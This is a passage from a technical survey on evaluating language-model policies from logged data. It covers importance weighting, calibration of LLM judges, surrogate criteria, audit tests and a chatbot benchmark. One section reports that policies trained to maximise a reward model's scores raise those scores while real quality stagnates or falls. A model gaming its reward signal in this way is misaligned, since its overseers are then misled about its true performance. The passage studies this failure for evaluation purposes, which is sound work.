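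*Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (2026) limits this risk by mixing the targeted probabilities with uniform ones. In the running example, an equal mixture takes about 766 labels, compared with 526 for the ideal plan and 2,023 for the random one. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (Ma and Candès, 2026) instead learns a smooth rule that turns uncertainty scores into labelling probabilities, chosen to minimise the estimate's variance.

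Labelling cannot add responses to the log. The ideal plan needs 447 long responses, which requires a log of about 2,235 rows. A log of 1,000 rows has about 200. Even if experts labelled all 1,000 rows, the standard error would be 0.037, or 0.028 with a perfect reward model. To reduce it further, the evaluator needs more data from the target policy or from a logging policy closer to it.

### Labels that users choose to give

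The proof assumes that the evaluator set the labelling probabilities, but in many logs the gold labels are ratings that users chose to give. The evaluator can still estimate e from the recorded features if labels are missing at random, meaning that the chance of a label does not depend on its value, given everything recorded about the row. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* does this for satisfaction ratings. Its model of which turns users rate has an AUC of 0.712, so it gives a rated turn a higher probability than an unrated one 71% of the time. The AUC cannot show whether dissatisfied users rate more often than satisfied users with the same recorded features.

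If they do, the labels are missing not at random. Suppose users in the running example rate 10% of good responses and 30% of bad ones. An evaluator who treats the ratings as a random sample of the log gets an estimate of 0.31 instead of 0.52. Estimating a separate labelling probability for each combination of length and verdict lowers the estimate slightly further, to 0.29. Bad responses are overrepresented among the rated ones in every group, so no grouping by recorded features removes the error.

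Wei, Qu and Miao (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs*, address this problem for sequences of decisions. In their medical example, patients with worsening symptoms may skip a questionnaire, but the hospital still records their later test results. They use the next recorded state as a "shadow variable", which must be related to the reward but, given the state, action and reward, unrelated to whether the reward was recorded. They use the rows with rewards to learn a bridge function b of the state, action and next state. For any given reward, the average of b equals that reward. They then use b in place of the missing rewards.

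For a chatbot, the next state might be whether the user returns the next day. Suppose 70% of users return after a good response and 30% after a bad one. The bridge function b is then 1.75 for a return and −0.75 otherwise, because 0.7 × 1.75 − 0.3 × 0.75 = 1 and 0.3 × 1.75 − 0.7 × 0.75 = 0. This is the Rogan–Gladen correction with the user's return as the imperfect test. Overrating bad responses does no harm here, because the return rates are calculated separately for good and bad responses. But the same weakness applies, because a next state only loosely related to the reward gives large values of b and a noisy estimate.

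The judge score could also act as the shadow variable within each length group of the running example. Among the rated long responses, the judge still passes 80% of the good ones and fails 40% of the bad ones, so a separate Rogan–Gladen correction for each length recovers 0.52. This works only because whether a user rates a response in the example depends on quality alone. The correction fails if users tend to rate responses with an irritating style and the judge's score also depends on that style.

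Wei and colleagues also assume that every reward level has some chance of being recorded and that the next state distinguishes all the levels. With a finite number of states and rewards, this requires at least as many possible next states as reward levels. They prove that their estimator converges to the policy's value and report strong results on simulated data and hospital records of sepsis. Their central assumption cannot be tested with the logged data, and it would be wrong for a chatbot if loyal users rate more and return more regardless of response quality. A small random sample of expert labels removes the need for this assumption.

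### Weights that are unknown or badly computed

Errors in the weights affect both the scores and the residuals. If the logging policy is misjudged as before (70% short responses instead of 80%), the estimator without a reward model converges to 0.40 however many gold labels there are, while a correct reward model would restore 0.52. Dudík and colleagues note that engineering constraints make perfect estimates of the logging probabilities rare in web search and internet advertising. *JUBILEE* (2026), a benchmark for off-policy evaluation in debt collection, includes the estimator from *CANDOR* that combines logged data with annotations. It cautions that this estimator's guarantee requires exact weights, which only one auxiliary test problem has.

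For language models, the evaluator can in principle calculate the weights exactly. The usual procedure, called teacher forcing, feeds the recorded response to each model and adds up the log probabilities the model assigns to the response's tokens. Landesberg and Narayan found this unreliable in practice. They suspect the causes are differences in how systems split text into tokens and randomness in the providers' software. At the time of their paper, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not support teacher forcing for chat models, and Fireworks AI was the only host of open models where they found it reliable.

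Small errors in token log probability ratios accumulate over a long response. Suppose each token's ratio has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05 on the log scale. Over 500 tokens, the error in the log weight has a standard deviation of about 1.1. Even if the two policies were identical, so that every weight should be 1, these errors would reduce the effective sample size to about 29% of the number of logged responses. Landesberg and Narayan found a similar figure, 26%, when they compared a model with itself.

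### Effective sample size and overlap

From a set of calculated weights, the effective sample size is

ESS = (Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ²

The effective sample size equals n when all the weights are equal and approaches 1 when a single row dominates. A low value is a clear warning, but a high value doesn't show that the log contains the responses the target policy would give. For example, a log of ten short responses, each with a weight of 0.25, has an effective sample size of 10, the maximum, even though it contains none of the long responses that make up 80% of the target policy's output.

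Smoothing the weights can raise the effective sample size without adding any information. Landesberg and Narayan smooth them by fitting increasing and decreasing functions of the judge score and combining the results. A simpler version replaces each weight with the average weight of all rows with the same verdict. In the running example, this gives passed responses a weight of 1.10 and failed ones 0.84, and the effective sample size rises from 31% of the log to 98%. The weighted average judge score is still 0.68, but the weighted average gold label becomes 0.61 instead of 0.52. Short and long responses with the same verdict now get the same weight, even though the judge's bias depends on length. In Landesberg and Narayan's chatbot experiment, smoothing raised the effective sample size from below 1% to above 80% for three policies, but the reweighted estimates still ranked policies no better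 than chance.

To explain this failure, they derive a coverage-limited efficiency bound. Let T be a set of prompts and responses typical of the target policy. Let α be its share under the target policy, β its share under the logging policy, and σ_T² the smallest variance of the gold label within T. Then

standard error ≥ (σ_T × α/√(βn)) × √(1 + χ²_T)

where χ²_T measures how much the two policies differ within T. The derivation is short. The weights in T average α/β, so their mean square is (α/β)² × (1 + χ²_T). T makes up a share β of the log, and each row adds at least σ_T² of noise that no prediction can remove. The variance is therefore at least β(α/β)² × (1 + χ²_T) × σ_T²/n, whose square root is the bound.

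In the running example, let T be the long responses, so α = 0.8, β = 0.2, σ_T = 0.5 and χ²_T = 0. The bound, which a perfect reward model achieves, is 0.89/√n, or 0.028 for 1,000 rows. A standard error of 0.025 requires at least 1,280 rows. If only 2% of the logging policy's responses were long, it would require at least 12,800 rows. *Off-Policy Evaluation via Adaptive Weighting with Data from Contextual Bandits* reaches a similar conclusion for doubly robust estimators, whose variance depends largely on how similar the target policy is to the logging probabilities.

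This derivation uses the true weights. An estimator with smoothed weights can have a smaller standard error than the bound, but smoothing introduces bias, like the 0.61 above. Landesberg and Narayan therefore recommend measuring overlap directly. They set a minimum for the average log probability per token under the target model, chosen so that 90% of the model's own responses reach it. T is the set of responses that reach this minimum, and the share of logged responses in T is the target-typicality coverage. If this coverage is below 0.70, they advise against relying on the log. They chose 0.70 for about 5,000 rows and policy differences of about 0.02, so it is not a general constant.

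The threshold also addresses only part of the problem. With α at 0.9, a fall in coverage from 0.70 to 0.19 only raises the factor α/√β from 1.1 to 2.1, but they report standard errors that grew by factors of 24 to 61 for three policies with coverage between 0.19 and 0.49. By their formula, most of that growth must come from differences within T, though errors in the calculated weights would produce the same pattern. They acknowledge that they can't cleanly separate the effects of bad weights and poor overlap. An evaluator should check for both, for example by computing a policy's weights against itself before trusting the weights for a different policy.

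### Confidence intervals with simulated data

Mandyam, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *PERRY*, test whether a weighted correction gives valid intervals when the cheap data come from a simulator. They have real trajectories from the logging policy, with true rewards, and train a generative model to produce artificial ones. Their method DR-PPI splits the real data in half. It trains the simulator on one half, lets the target policy act in it, and averages the simulated returns (total rewards). It then corrects this average with the other half:

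correction = mean of [ w × real return − average simulated return from the same starting state ]

The two halves then swap roles, and the final estimate averages the two results. The interval's width is computed from the sum of the variances of the simulated average and the correction. The researchers prove that its coverage reaches the intended level in large samples even if the simulator is wrong, provided the weights are correct and bounded.

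They tested it on an inventory simulator, a sepsis simulator, a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah, and hospital records of potassium treatment from the MIMIC-IV database. The table compares the widths of 95% intervals from DR-PPI and from importance sampling on the real data alone. The coverage figures come from 25 repetitions for HalfCheetah and 50 for the others.

| Test | True value | Width, importance sampling (normal) | Width, importance sampling (bootstrap) | Width, DR-PPI | Coverage, DR-PPI |
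|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | −429 | 1,930 | 1,982 | 1,918 | 96% |
| Sepsis | −0.56 | 1.58 | 1.48 | 1.19 | 96% |
| HalfCheetah | 1,976 | 282 | 272 | 282 | 96% |
| MIMIC-IV | 0.75 | 1.19 | 1.09 | 1.19 | 98% |

DR-PPI's intervals kept their coverage but were clearly narrower only for sepsis. Treating simulated trajectories as additional real data gave much narrower intervals that missed the true value. In the inventory test, one such interval ran from −808 to −754.

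The gains are small because the weight multiplies the whole real return, while the simulated return subtracted from it depends only on the starting state. The simulator can therefore remove variation between starting states but not the variation caused by the weights. In the running example, where all prompts are alike, DR-PPI would be no more precise than importance sampling. The estimator at the start of this section instead multiplies the weight by a residual, so a good prediction reduces the noise before the weight amplifies it.

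A companion method, CP-Gen, gives an interval for a particular starting state, such as patients at one stage of a disease. It uses conformal prediction, which builds intervals from the spread of past errors. CP-Gen compares the returns of real and simulated trajectories from similar starting states, reweights the differences towards the target policy, and adds their central 95% range to the simulated estimate. Coverage ranged from 92% to 98% in the four tests. In theory, coverage can fall somewhat because the method pools trajectories that are similar but not identical.

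Errors in the logging probabilities did more damage. In the inventory problem, the logging policy chose each of 11 actions with equal probability, about 0.091. Mandyam and colleagues gave their methods probabilities that were too high for five actions and too low for five others. DR-PPI's coverage fell from 96% to 90% with errors of 0.01, and to 72% with errors of 0.03. At the same two error sizes, CP-Gen's coverage fell from 98% to 84% and 80%, respectively. Each trajectory had 20 steps, so the errors multiplied, as token errors do in a long response.

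The researchers also cap the largest weights at a level that grows with √n, and their theory does not account for the resulting bias. They suggest using the narrower of the DR-PPI interval and the bootstrap interval from importance sampling. Choosing after seeing both can lower the coverage, and they leave a rigorous rule to future work. Every real trajectory in their tests had its true reward, so the results support weighted corrections of a biased simulator. A log with few gold labels would add the second variance term, which would widen the intervals further.

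## When a correction learned on one policy is used on another

Developers tend to collect gold labels once, on the current policy's responses, and reuse them for later policies, usually without importance weights. They fit a calibration map f from judge scores to gold labels on responses from the current (logging) policy, have the judge score fresh responses from the later (target) policy, apply f to those scores, and average the results. The average can be wrong if responses with the same judge score have different average gold labels under the two policies.

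### The error of a reused map

The error follows from one line of algebra, which Landesberg and Narayan make the basis of their method:

V(π) − E_π[f] = E_π[Y − f]

The left side is the true value minus the reused estimate, and the right side is the mean residual under the target policy. The identity holds for any judge and any map. The map transports if the mean residual is zero.

In the running example, the log's gold labels give f = 0.48/0.62 ≈ 0.774 for a pass and 0.10/0.38 ≈ 0.263 for a fail. On the log, the map recovers the logging policy's true value exactly, since 0.62 × 0.774 + 0.38 × 0.263 = 0.58. The judge passes 68% of the target policy's responses, so the map's estimate for that policy is 0.68 × 0.774 + 0.32 × 0.263 ≈ 0.611. The true value is 0.52, so the mean residual is −0.091. Most of the error comes from the passed responses, of which only 62% are good under the target policy.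 The map removes less than half of the raw judge's error of 0.16 and still wrongly ranks the target policy above the logging policy.

More gold labels from the log would only narrow the interval around the wrong value. With 400 gold labels, a 95% interval that accounts for uncertainty in the fitted map is typically 0.611 ± 0.042, and such intervals contain the true value, 0.52, in about 1% of repetitions.

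Adding response length to the map fixes the problem. The map then has one value for each combination of verdict and length. These four values are the same for both policies, so the map's average over the target policy's responses is 0.52. However, the interval widens to ±0.086 because only about 80 of the 400 labelled responses are long.

An evaluator could find this problem before buying any new labels. Under the simpler map, the mean residual in the log is +0.03 for short responses and −0.12 for long ones, and these cancel out because 80% of the logged responses are short. But the evaluator would have to think to check length, and with 80 long responses, the −0.12 error reaches significance only about 57% of the time.

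### Conditions that would make the error zero

The strongest condition comes from medical statistics, where Prentice asked in 1989 when a quick measurement, or surrogate, can replace a slower outcome in a clinical trial. *Informed decision‐making* quotes him as saying that a test for an effect of treatment on the surrogate should also be a valid test for an effect on the true outcome. His key criterion is that, once the surrogate is known, the treatment gives no further information about the outcome. For a learned judge, this means that responses with the same score must be equally likely to be good, whichever policy wrote them.

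Medical researchers treat this criterion with caution. *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events*, a review of artery-wall thickness in trials of cholesterol-lowering drugs, notes that a marker may meet the criteria for one intervention but not for others. The reporting guideline *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* calls the criteria conceptually important but of limited use in practice.

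Athey and colleagues brought the idea into economics with the surrogate index, which combines several short-term outcomes into one prediction of a long-term outcome. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists its three assumptions:

- Treatment assignment in the experiment is unconfounded, given the background variables.
- Treatment carries no further information about the outcome, given the surrogates and background variables (surrogacy).
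- The relation between surrogates and outcome is the same in the experiment as in the sample that supplied the outcomes (comparability).

The first condition is easy to meet for language models, because both policies can answer the same prompts. When all the gold labels come from the logging policy, the other two conditions amount to Prentice's criterion.

*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that using several short-term outcomes makes surrogacy more plausible, because together they are more likely to capture the whole effect of treatment. Adding length to the calibration map works in a similar way. However, surrogacy can fail even when the whole effect passes through the surrogate, as a small example from Zihao Chen shows. Let T be a randomised treatment, U a hidden trait, S = T + U the surrogate and Y = S +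 U the outcome. The treatment affects Y only through S. Yet among people with the same S, those who received the treatment have a lower U, so E[Y|S,T] = 2S − T, which still depends on T.

Judge scores are especially prone to this problem. Landesberg and Narayan point out that a score is a measurement of the response, not a cause of its quality. The response determines both the score and the gold label, so any feature that affects them differently, such as length in the running example, can act as U.

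A second condition, which Lee and colleagues use to justify the Rogan–Gladen correction, is that the judge's sensitivity q₁ and specificity q₀ stay the same. It may look like a weaker form of surrogacy, but neither condition implies the other. The odds that a passed response is good are

[V/(1 − V)] × [q₁/(1 − q₀)].

Stable error rates justify reusing the Rogan–Gladen correction on another policy, and surrogacy justifies reusing the calibration map. Surrogacy means that a response with a given verdict has the same odds of being good under both policies. If the error rates stay the same but the share of good responses, V, changes, these odds change too. Two policies of different quality therefore can't satisfy both conditions unless the judge is always right or always wrong.

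Landesberg and Narayan confirmed this on pairs of chatbot answers, where the first answer won about 51% of the time. They varied the share of wins in the gold sample but kept the test data the same. Rogan–Gladen's average bias stayed below 0.007, while the calibration map was 0.14 too low with 30% wins in the gold sample and 0.14 too high with 70%. The running example violates both conditions. The judge's specificity is 67% for the logging policy and 46% for the target policy, and the share of passed responses that are good falls from 77% to 62%.

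The weakest condition is transport itself, which requires the mean residual to be zero under the target policy. Surrogacy guarantees transport for a correctly estimated map, but transport can also hold because errors cancel out. Transport is enough for an unbiased estimate of V(π), but the map may still be inaccurate for particular topics or users, and the errors may not cancel under the next policy. In the running example, the map's error is 0.151 times the share of long responses, minus 0.030. It is zero when 20% of responses are long, as in the log, and grows by 0.015 with each further ten percentage points.

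### Why a new policy tends to break them

A change in response style alone can make a correction learned on one policy fail on another. Landesberg and Narayan distinguish this from the more familiar problem of changing prompts, because the relation between score and quality can shift even when the prompts stay the same. Corrections can also fail without any optimisation against the judge. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) describes such a failure in calibration maps moved from one task to another with the judge and responses held fixed.

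Training against the judge adds to the risk. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) analyses the usual procedure, in which developers train a reward model on human preferences between an initial policy's responses, then train the policy to maximise the reward model's scores. As the policy changes, its responses become less like the reward model's training data. Its scores keep rising, but the quality of its responses, as people judge it, stagnates or falls.

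Their explanation also applies to calibration maps. A reward model that can't represent human preferences exactly can only approximate them, and the best approximation for the initial policy's responses is generally not the best for a later policy's. Even unlimited preference data from the initial policy would not remove this difference. The two-value map in the running example is also an approximation, because it averages over short and long responses in the proportions found in the log.

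Ackermann and colleagues periodically retrain the reward model, reweighting the original preferences to resemble the current policy's responses. In tests on summarisation and chatbot data, this gave better policies than standard training and needed no new labels. The map can be corrected in the same way. With importance weights, the log's gold labels give the same map as gold labels from the target policy would, and the target estimate becomes 0.52. Large weights are still a problem, as is usual with importance weighting, and the error bound that Ackermann and colleagues prove grows in proportion to the largest weight.

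Some judge errors matter more than others during training. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that a response generally does not gain probability if its score is below the policy's initial average. Errors on very improbable responses also have little effect, although the guarantee requires those responses to be less probable the longer training lasts. The most dangerous errors are therefore high scores for bad responses that the policy already gives fairly often. The analysis assumes a simplified policy with a single prompt and exact gradients, but their experiments with language models support its practical use. Ranking measures that accounted for these differences usually predicted the results of training better than plain accuracy, though sometimes still poorly.

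In the running example, the map stays accurate when responses are selected by score alone. If a developer keeps the logging policy, samples several responses to each prompt, and delivers one that the judge passes, 77.4% of the passing responses delivered are good, as the map predicts. Gradient training differs because, in the equations of Shang and colleagues, reinforcing one response also raises the probability of others with similar features. If the judge passes long responses more often, training can make all long responses more common, including the bad ones it passes. As the share of long responses in the running example rises from 20% to 100%, the map's estimate rises from 0.58 to 0.62, while the true value falls from 0.58 to 0.50.

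Training can also push scores above any in the gold sample. The map Landesberg and Narayan use is flat beyond its highest calibrated score, so it cannot show whether quality rises or falls there. They treat it as a warning sign when more than 5% of scores fall outside the calibrated range.

### Sharing one calibration between two models

Fiedler studies the reuse of error rates in comparisons between models. An evaluator measures the judge's sensitivity and specificity on model B's answers, then applies the Rogan–Gladen correction to both A and B. Most of the formula cancels in the subtraction:

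estimated difference = (p_A − p_B)/J_B

Here p is each model's pass rate and J_B is the judge's Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) on model B. The shared correction only divides the raw difference by J_B. Since J_B lies between 0 and 1 for any useful imperfect judge, the correction enlarges the difference and can't change its sign. If the wrong model has the higher raw score, the shared correction widens its lead.

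The bias of model A's corrected value is

[V_A × Δq₁ − (1 − V_A) × Δq₀]/J_B,

where Δq₁ and Δq₀ are the judge's sensitivity and specificity on A minus those on B. A given mismatch in error rates does more damage when J_B is small. Suppose A's true accuracy is 75% and both of the judge's rates are 0.025 higher for A than for B. The bias is 0.021 if J_B is 0.6 and 0.042 if it is 0.3. Fiedler shows that switching to PPI++ does not help. If the gold labels come from another model, the only weight that makes PPI++ unbiased under stable error rates is 1/J, which turns it into Rogan–Gladen. Noise grows as well, with one part of the variance proportional to 1/J² and another to 1/J⁴.

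In Fiedler's simulations, one model had a true advantage of 0.05, and sensitivity equaled specificity. In the first set, J was 0.05 higher for the better model, and the overall level of J varied. Intervals from the shared correction contained the true difference too rarely even at moderate J, and their coverage worsened as J fell. In the second set, J was 0.3 for the weaker model, and the gap in J between the models varied. The raw scores were biased even with no gap, because a judge with J = 0.3 shrinks the true difference to 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015. Once the gap reached 0.3, the shared correction had a larger bias and lower coverage than the raw scores. PPI++ with gold labels from each model stayed close to its intended coverage throughout the first set and was comparatively stable in the second.

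The main test compares Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro, extended from biology to four subjects. The models wrote out their reasoning, and a judge decided whether it led to the correct answer without seeing the final choice. Fiedler used a random third of the questions for calibration and the rest for testing. The shared correction used gold labels only from Qwen, as if Qwen were the current model and there were no budget to label outputs from a new model, Gemma. PPI++ used the same total number of labels, split between the two models. The table gives Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, with 95% intervals.

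| Subject and judge | J on Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5 | True difference | Raw scores | Shared Rogan–Gladen | PPI++ with each model's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | 0.40, 0.52 | +0.003 | −0.046 (−0.078 to −0.016) | −0.089 (−0.156 to −0.030) | −0.009 (−0.084 to +0.059) |
| Mathematics, Gemma 4 31B | 0.64, 0.67 | +0.003 | −0.038 (−0.070 to −0.007) | −0.057 (−0.106 to −0.010) | −0.008 (−0.083 to +0.060) |
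| Biology, Mistral Large | 0.09, 0.38 | +0.048 | −0.127 (−0.173 to −0.079) | −0.330 (−0.493 to −0.194) | +0.149 (+0.059 to +0.237) |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | 0.18, 0.53 | +0.048 | −0.115 (−0.165 to −0.063) | −0.218 (−0.341 to −0.117) | +0.137 (+0.042 to +0.224) |
| Law, Mistral Large | 0.14, 0.18 | +0.026 | +0.025 (−0.014 to +0.064) | +0.126 (−0.071 to +0.374) | +0.011 (−0.077 to +0.103) |
| Law, Gemma 4 31B | 0.39, 0.49 | +0.026 | −0.040 (−0.083 to +0.005) | −0.081 (−0.177 to +0.011) | +0.010 (−0.076 to +0.096) |
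| Engineering, Mistral Large | 0.34, 0.45 | +0.012 | +0.093 (+0.056 to +0.128) | +0.208 (+0.122 to +0.319) | +0.044 (−0.049 to +0.133) |
| Engineering, Gemma 4 31B | 0.37, 0.43 | +0.012 | +0.012 (−0.019 to +0.043) | +0.029 (−0.046 to +0.108) | +0.055 (−0.039 to +0.148) |

The shared correction was further from the truth than the raw scores in all eight rows, and its interval missed the true difference in six. In biology, where the wrong model already had the higher raw score, the shared correction with Mistral Large increased Gemma's apparent deficit from 0.127 to 0.330. The main cause was that the judge's sensitivity differed between the two models. Mistral Large passed 99% of Qwen's correct biology answers but only 75% of Gemma's. Gemma 4 31B showed nearly the same gap when it was the judge, so a judge's preference for its own model family can't explain it.

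Rogan–Gladen was still unreliable in biology when each model had its own labels. Even with twice as many labels, its interval for the comparison under Mistral Large ran from −0.635 to +0.528. PPI++ was the most reliable method, but it overstated Gemma's lead in biology, and one of its eight intervals did not contain the true value. All the biology estimates use the same random split of 717 questions, so an unlucky split could account for both overestimates. Two of the raw comparisons, in law and engineering, were almost exactly right because the judge's errors on the two models canceled.

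Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between them, ΔJ, with confidence intervals. An interval for ΔJ that excludes zero is a strong warning against sharing a correction between the models, but one that includes zero is little evidence that sharing is safe, as the mathematics results show. The bias formula suggests that ΔJ can also hide bias, because it adds the changes in sensitivity and specificity, while the bias depends on a weighted difference between them. Changes in opposite directions therefore offset each other in ΔJ but add up in the bias. In engineering, Mistral Large's specificity was 0.159 lower for Gemma and its sensitivity was 0.055 higher. The interval for ΔJ included zero, yet the formula gives a bias of about 0.26 in Gemma's estimated accuracy. Evaluators should therefore look at sensitivity and specificity separately, or estimate the bias itself.

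*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) found a similar problem with judges for AI agents. The study calibrated each judge on one agent's labelled records and applied the Rogan–Gladen correction to another agent. The average error in comparisons rose from 4.3 to 6.7 percentage points, and the correction did worse than the raw judge in 58% of 180 comparisons. The increase is uncertain, because one method gave a 95% interval of 1.11 to 2.11 for the ratio of the errors, but another gave 0.98 to 1.98, which includes 1. The study attributes the failure to differences in the judges' error rates between agents, not just to the noise that any correction adds.

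### Testing the mean residual

Landesberg and Narayan propose testing whether the correction transports to the target policy. The evaluator draws a random sample of the target policy's responses, gets gold labels for them, and tests whether the mean residual Y − f differs from zero. If it does, the evaluator refits the map with labels from the target policy or declines to report a value. They suggest about 50 to 200 labels per policy.

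Medical and economic studies often can't run this test because the long-term outcomes in the new experiment do not exist yet. An evaluator of language models can buy gold labels at any time, and so can test the assumption. The difficulty is giving the test enough power to detect a real error.

In the running example, the residuals have a standard deviation of about 0.49 under the target policy. The next table shows the power to detect the map's error of 0.091. The last column uses the stricter 1.25% significance level that Landesberg and Narayan adopt when they test four policies at once.

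| Gold labels from the target policy | Standard error of the mean residual | Power at the 5% level | Power at the 1.25% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.069 | 26% | 12% |
| 100 | 0.049 | 46% | 26% |
| 200 | 0.035 | 75% | 55% |
| 228 | 0.032 | 80% | 62% |
| 324 | 0.027 | 92% | 80% |

With 100 labels, the map passes the audit more than half the time, even though its error is large enough to reverse the ranking of the two policies. At the 5% significance level, 100 labels give 80% power only for errors of about 0.14 or more. Halving the error roughly quadruples the number of labels needed to detect it.

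An error can be large enough to make a confidence interval unreliable but too small for an audit to detect consistently. With 400 gold labels from the log, the reused map's estimate has a standard error of 0.021, so an error of 0.04 reduces the interval's coverage to about 50%. An audit of 100 labels is likely to miss errors between roughly 0.04 and 0.14 fairly often, even though they are large enough to do this damage.

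Zihao Chen calls this the detection–damage gap and measured it for online experiments. His diagnostic compares the surrogate index with PPI++, which remains valid without surrogacy if labelling is random. On data from an email-marketing experiment with 64,000 customers, the surrogate index had a bias of 24.9% and its 95% intervals covered the true effect only 7.2% of the time, but the diagnostic raised an alarm in just 11% of random splits. More data did not close the gap in his simulations. With ten times as many users, the diagnostic could detect smaller violations of surrogacy, but the intervals also narrowed, so even smaller violations could make them miss the true effect. He advises treating an alarm as a warning, but not treating the absence of one as proof that the surrogate index is valid.

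Errors can also cancel out in the mean. Landesberg and Narayan suggest dividing the responses into ten groups by score and checking the residuals in each. This is a stricter test, but each group has only a tenth of the labels.

### Using the audit's labels

An equivalence test treats the map as inaccurate unless the data show otherwise. The evaluator first chooses the largest acceptable error, say 0.05, and accepts the map only if a 90% interval for the mean residual lies entirely between −0.05 and 0.05. A small sample then leads to rejection instead of a pass. A map with an error of 0.05 or more has at most about a 5% chance of being accepted.

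This protection requires many gold labels when the judge is weak. In the running example, the map that includes length transports perfectly, yet it needs about 760 gold labels for an 80% chance of passing the equivalence test. The same labels could estimate V(π) directly to within ±0.036 without any judge. An equivalence test saves labels only if the residuals vary much less than the gold labels, which requires an accurate judge.

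The evaluator can instead add the audit's mean residual to the estimate. This is PPI with a map from another policy as the prediction, so the estimate is unbiased even if the map transports badly, provided that the evaluator picks the audit sample at random and fitted f without it. With 10,000 fresh responses, the typical interval in the running example is 0.52 ± 0.096 for 100 audit labels and ±0.068 for 200. Gold labels alone would give ±0.098 and ±0.069, so the old map barely narrows the interval here. It would narrow it more with a better judge, and the evaluator can see how much from the interval's width.

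Landesberg and Narayan mention this correction but prefer to withhold the estimate or refit the map, because the correction fixes only the mean. The policy's value depends only on the mean, but their objection applies if the evaluator also wants converted scores for individual responses or groups.

Correcting only when the test fails is a mistake. In the running example with 100 audit labels, the map passes the test 54% of the time, and the evaluator then reports an interval around the uncorrected estimate of 0.611. When the map fails, the sample has usually overstated the error, because only large observed residuals are significant. The reported intervals would contain the true value about 44% of the time, compared with 95% if the evaluator always added the residual.

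Zihao Chen tried a gradual version of the same idea, a weighted average that relies on the surrogate index when it agrees with PPI++ and moves towards PPI++ as they diverge. It still had a bias of 10.7% on the email-marketing data, and no adaptive weighting he studied avoided the gap. He recommends choosing PPI++ as the main analysis in advance, provided that labelling is random and each group has enough labelled outcomes. He recommends reporting the surrogate index only as a check on how much the result depends on its assumptions.

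## A benchmark of thirteen estimators on chatbot prompts

In the January 2026 version of their preprint, Landesberg and Narayan tested direct, importance-sampling and doubly robust estimators on the same chatbot prompts. Averaging calibrated judge scores over fresh responses worked best. Importance sampling on logged responses ranked the policies no better than chance, even though its confidence intervals nearly always contained the true values.

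### Policies, judge and gold scores

The researchers drew 5,000 opening prompts in English from Chatbot Arena and kept the 4,961 with usable log probabilities. Five policies answered every prompt. The logging policy, "base", was Llama 3.3 70B with a standard system prompt. "Clone" was the same model and prompt with a different random seed, and "premium" was the larger Llama 3.1 405B. The fourth policy was the base model with a prompt about searching parallel universes for the response that most improves the user's life. The fifth, "unhelpful", had instructions to confuse and mislead the user.

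GPT-4.1 nano was the judge and GPT-5 supplied the gold labels. Both scored every response from 0 to 100, and these scores were rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The two models received the same scoring instructions, so they may agree more closely than a judge and a human rater would. Any misjudgment they share doesn't count as an error. GPT-5 also scored each response only once, with random sampling switched on, which adds noise to the gold labels.

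*From Scores to Signs* (Sood, 2026) examined a public sample from this benchmark with 480 gold-labelled base responses. The correlation between judge and gold scores was only 0.39, and the judge gave exactly 0.85 to 61% of the responses. The mean judge score was 0.840 and the mean gold score was 0.754, so the judge's scores for the base policy were biased upward by about 0.09.

Landesberg and Narayan ran 13 estimators with gold labels on 5%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of the sample, at five sample sizes from 500 to about 5,000. They used 50 random draws for each combination, for a total of 16,250 runs.

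### Fitting the calibration map

All the estimators except the raw judge average used calibrated scores. The researchers fitted the calibration map by isotonic regression, which finds the nondecreasing function closest to the gold labels in squared error. The procedure sorts the gold-labelled responses by judge score and, wherever a gold label is lower than the one before it, replaces both with their average. It then merges neighbouring groups in the same way until the values never fall.

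Suppose five responses, ordered from lowest to highest judge score, have gold labels of 0.3, 0.6, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.7. Isotonic regression averages neighboring labels that are out of order, so the second and third become 0.5 each and the last two become 0.75 each. The fitted values average 0.56, the same as the original labels. Isotonic regression always preserves this average, so the map is correct on average for the gold sample used to fit it.

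A two-stage version also uses response length. It fits a smooth function of judge score and length, ranks the responses by that function, and applies isotonic regression to the ranks. In the running example, the one-stage map is the two-value map that gave 0.611 for the target policy. If the first stage adds an effect of length to an effect of the verdict, the two-stage map gives 0.504, which is closer to the true 0.52. A small error remains because, among responses the judge failed, the first stage ranks long ones below short ones even though a larger share of the long ones are good, and the second stage pools the two groups.

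### Coverage of the intervals

The table compares four ways to compute a 95% interval for the average judge score over fresh responses. The coverage ranges for the three calibrated methods come from eight combinations of sample size and gold share. The last column gives the spread of the actual errors in units of the reported standard error when 5% of responses have gold labels, and its values should be 1.

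| Method | Coverage | Spread of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | 0% | |
| Calibrated scores, map treated as known | 15–52% | 9.0 |
| Calibrated scores, jackknife | 70–89% | 3.1 |
| Calibrated scores, bootstrap with residual correction | 93–99% | 0.98 |

Chen and colleagues' tests with real human votes also gave 0% in several cases, so the raw scores can fail even when the gold labels don't come from GPT-5.

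The second method corrects much of the bias but does not account for the uncertainty of the fitted map. A standard error nine times too small would give coverage of about 17%, close to the 22% measured with 5% gold labels.

The jackknife estimates the missing uncertainty by dividing the gold sample into five parts and refitting the map five times, each time without one part. It then adds the variation among the five estimates to the reported variance. The interval is still too narrow, and the jackknife doesn't correct the upward bias found in the estimate.

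The bootstrap resamples the prompts 2,000 times. Each time, it refits the map and adds the mean out-of-fold residual from the gold sample. If all the gold labels come from the base policy, this residual can't correct the error that arises when the map doesn't transport to another policy.

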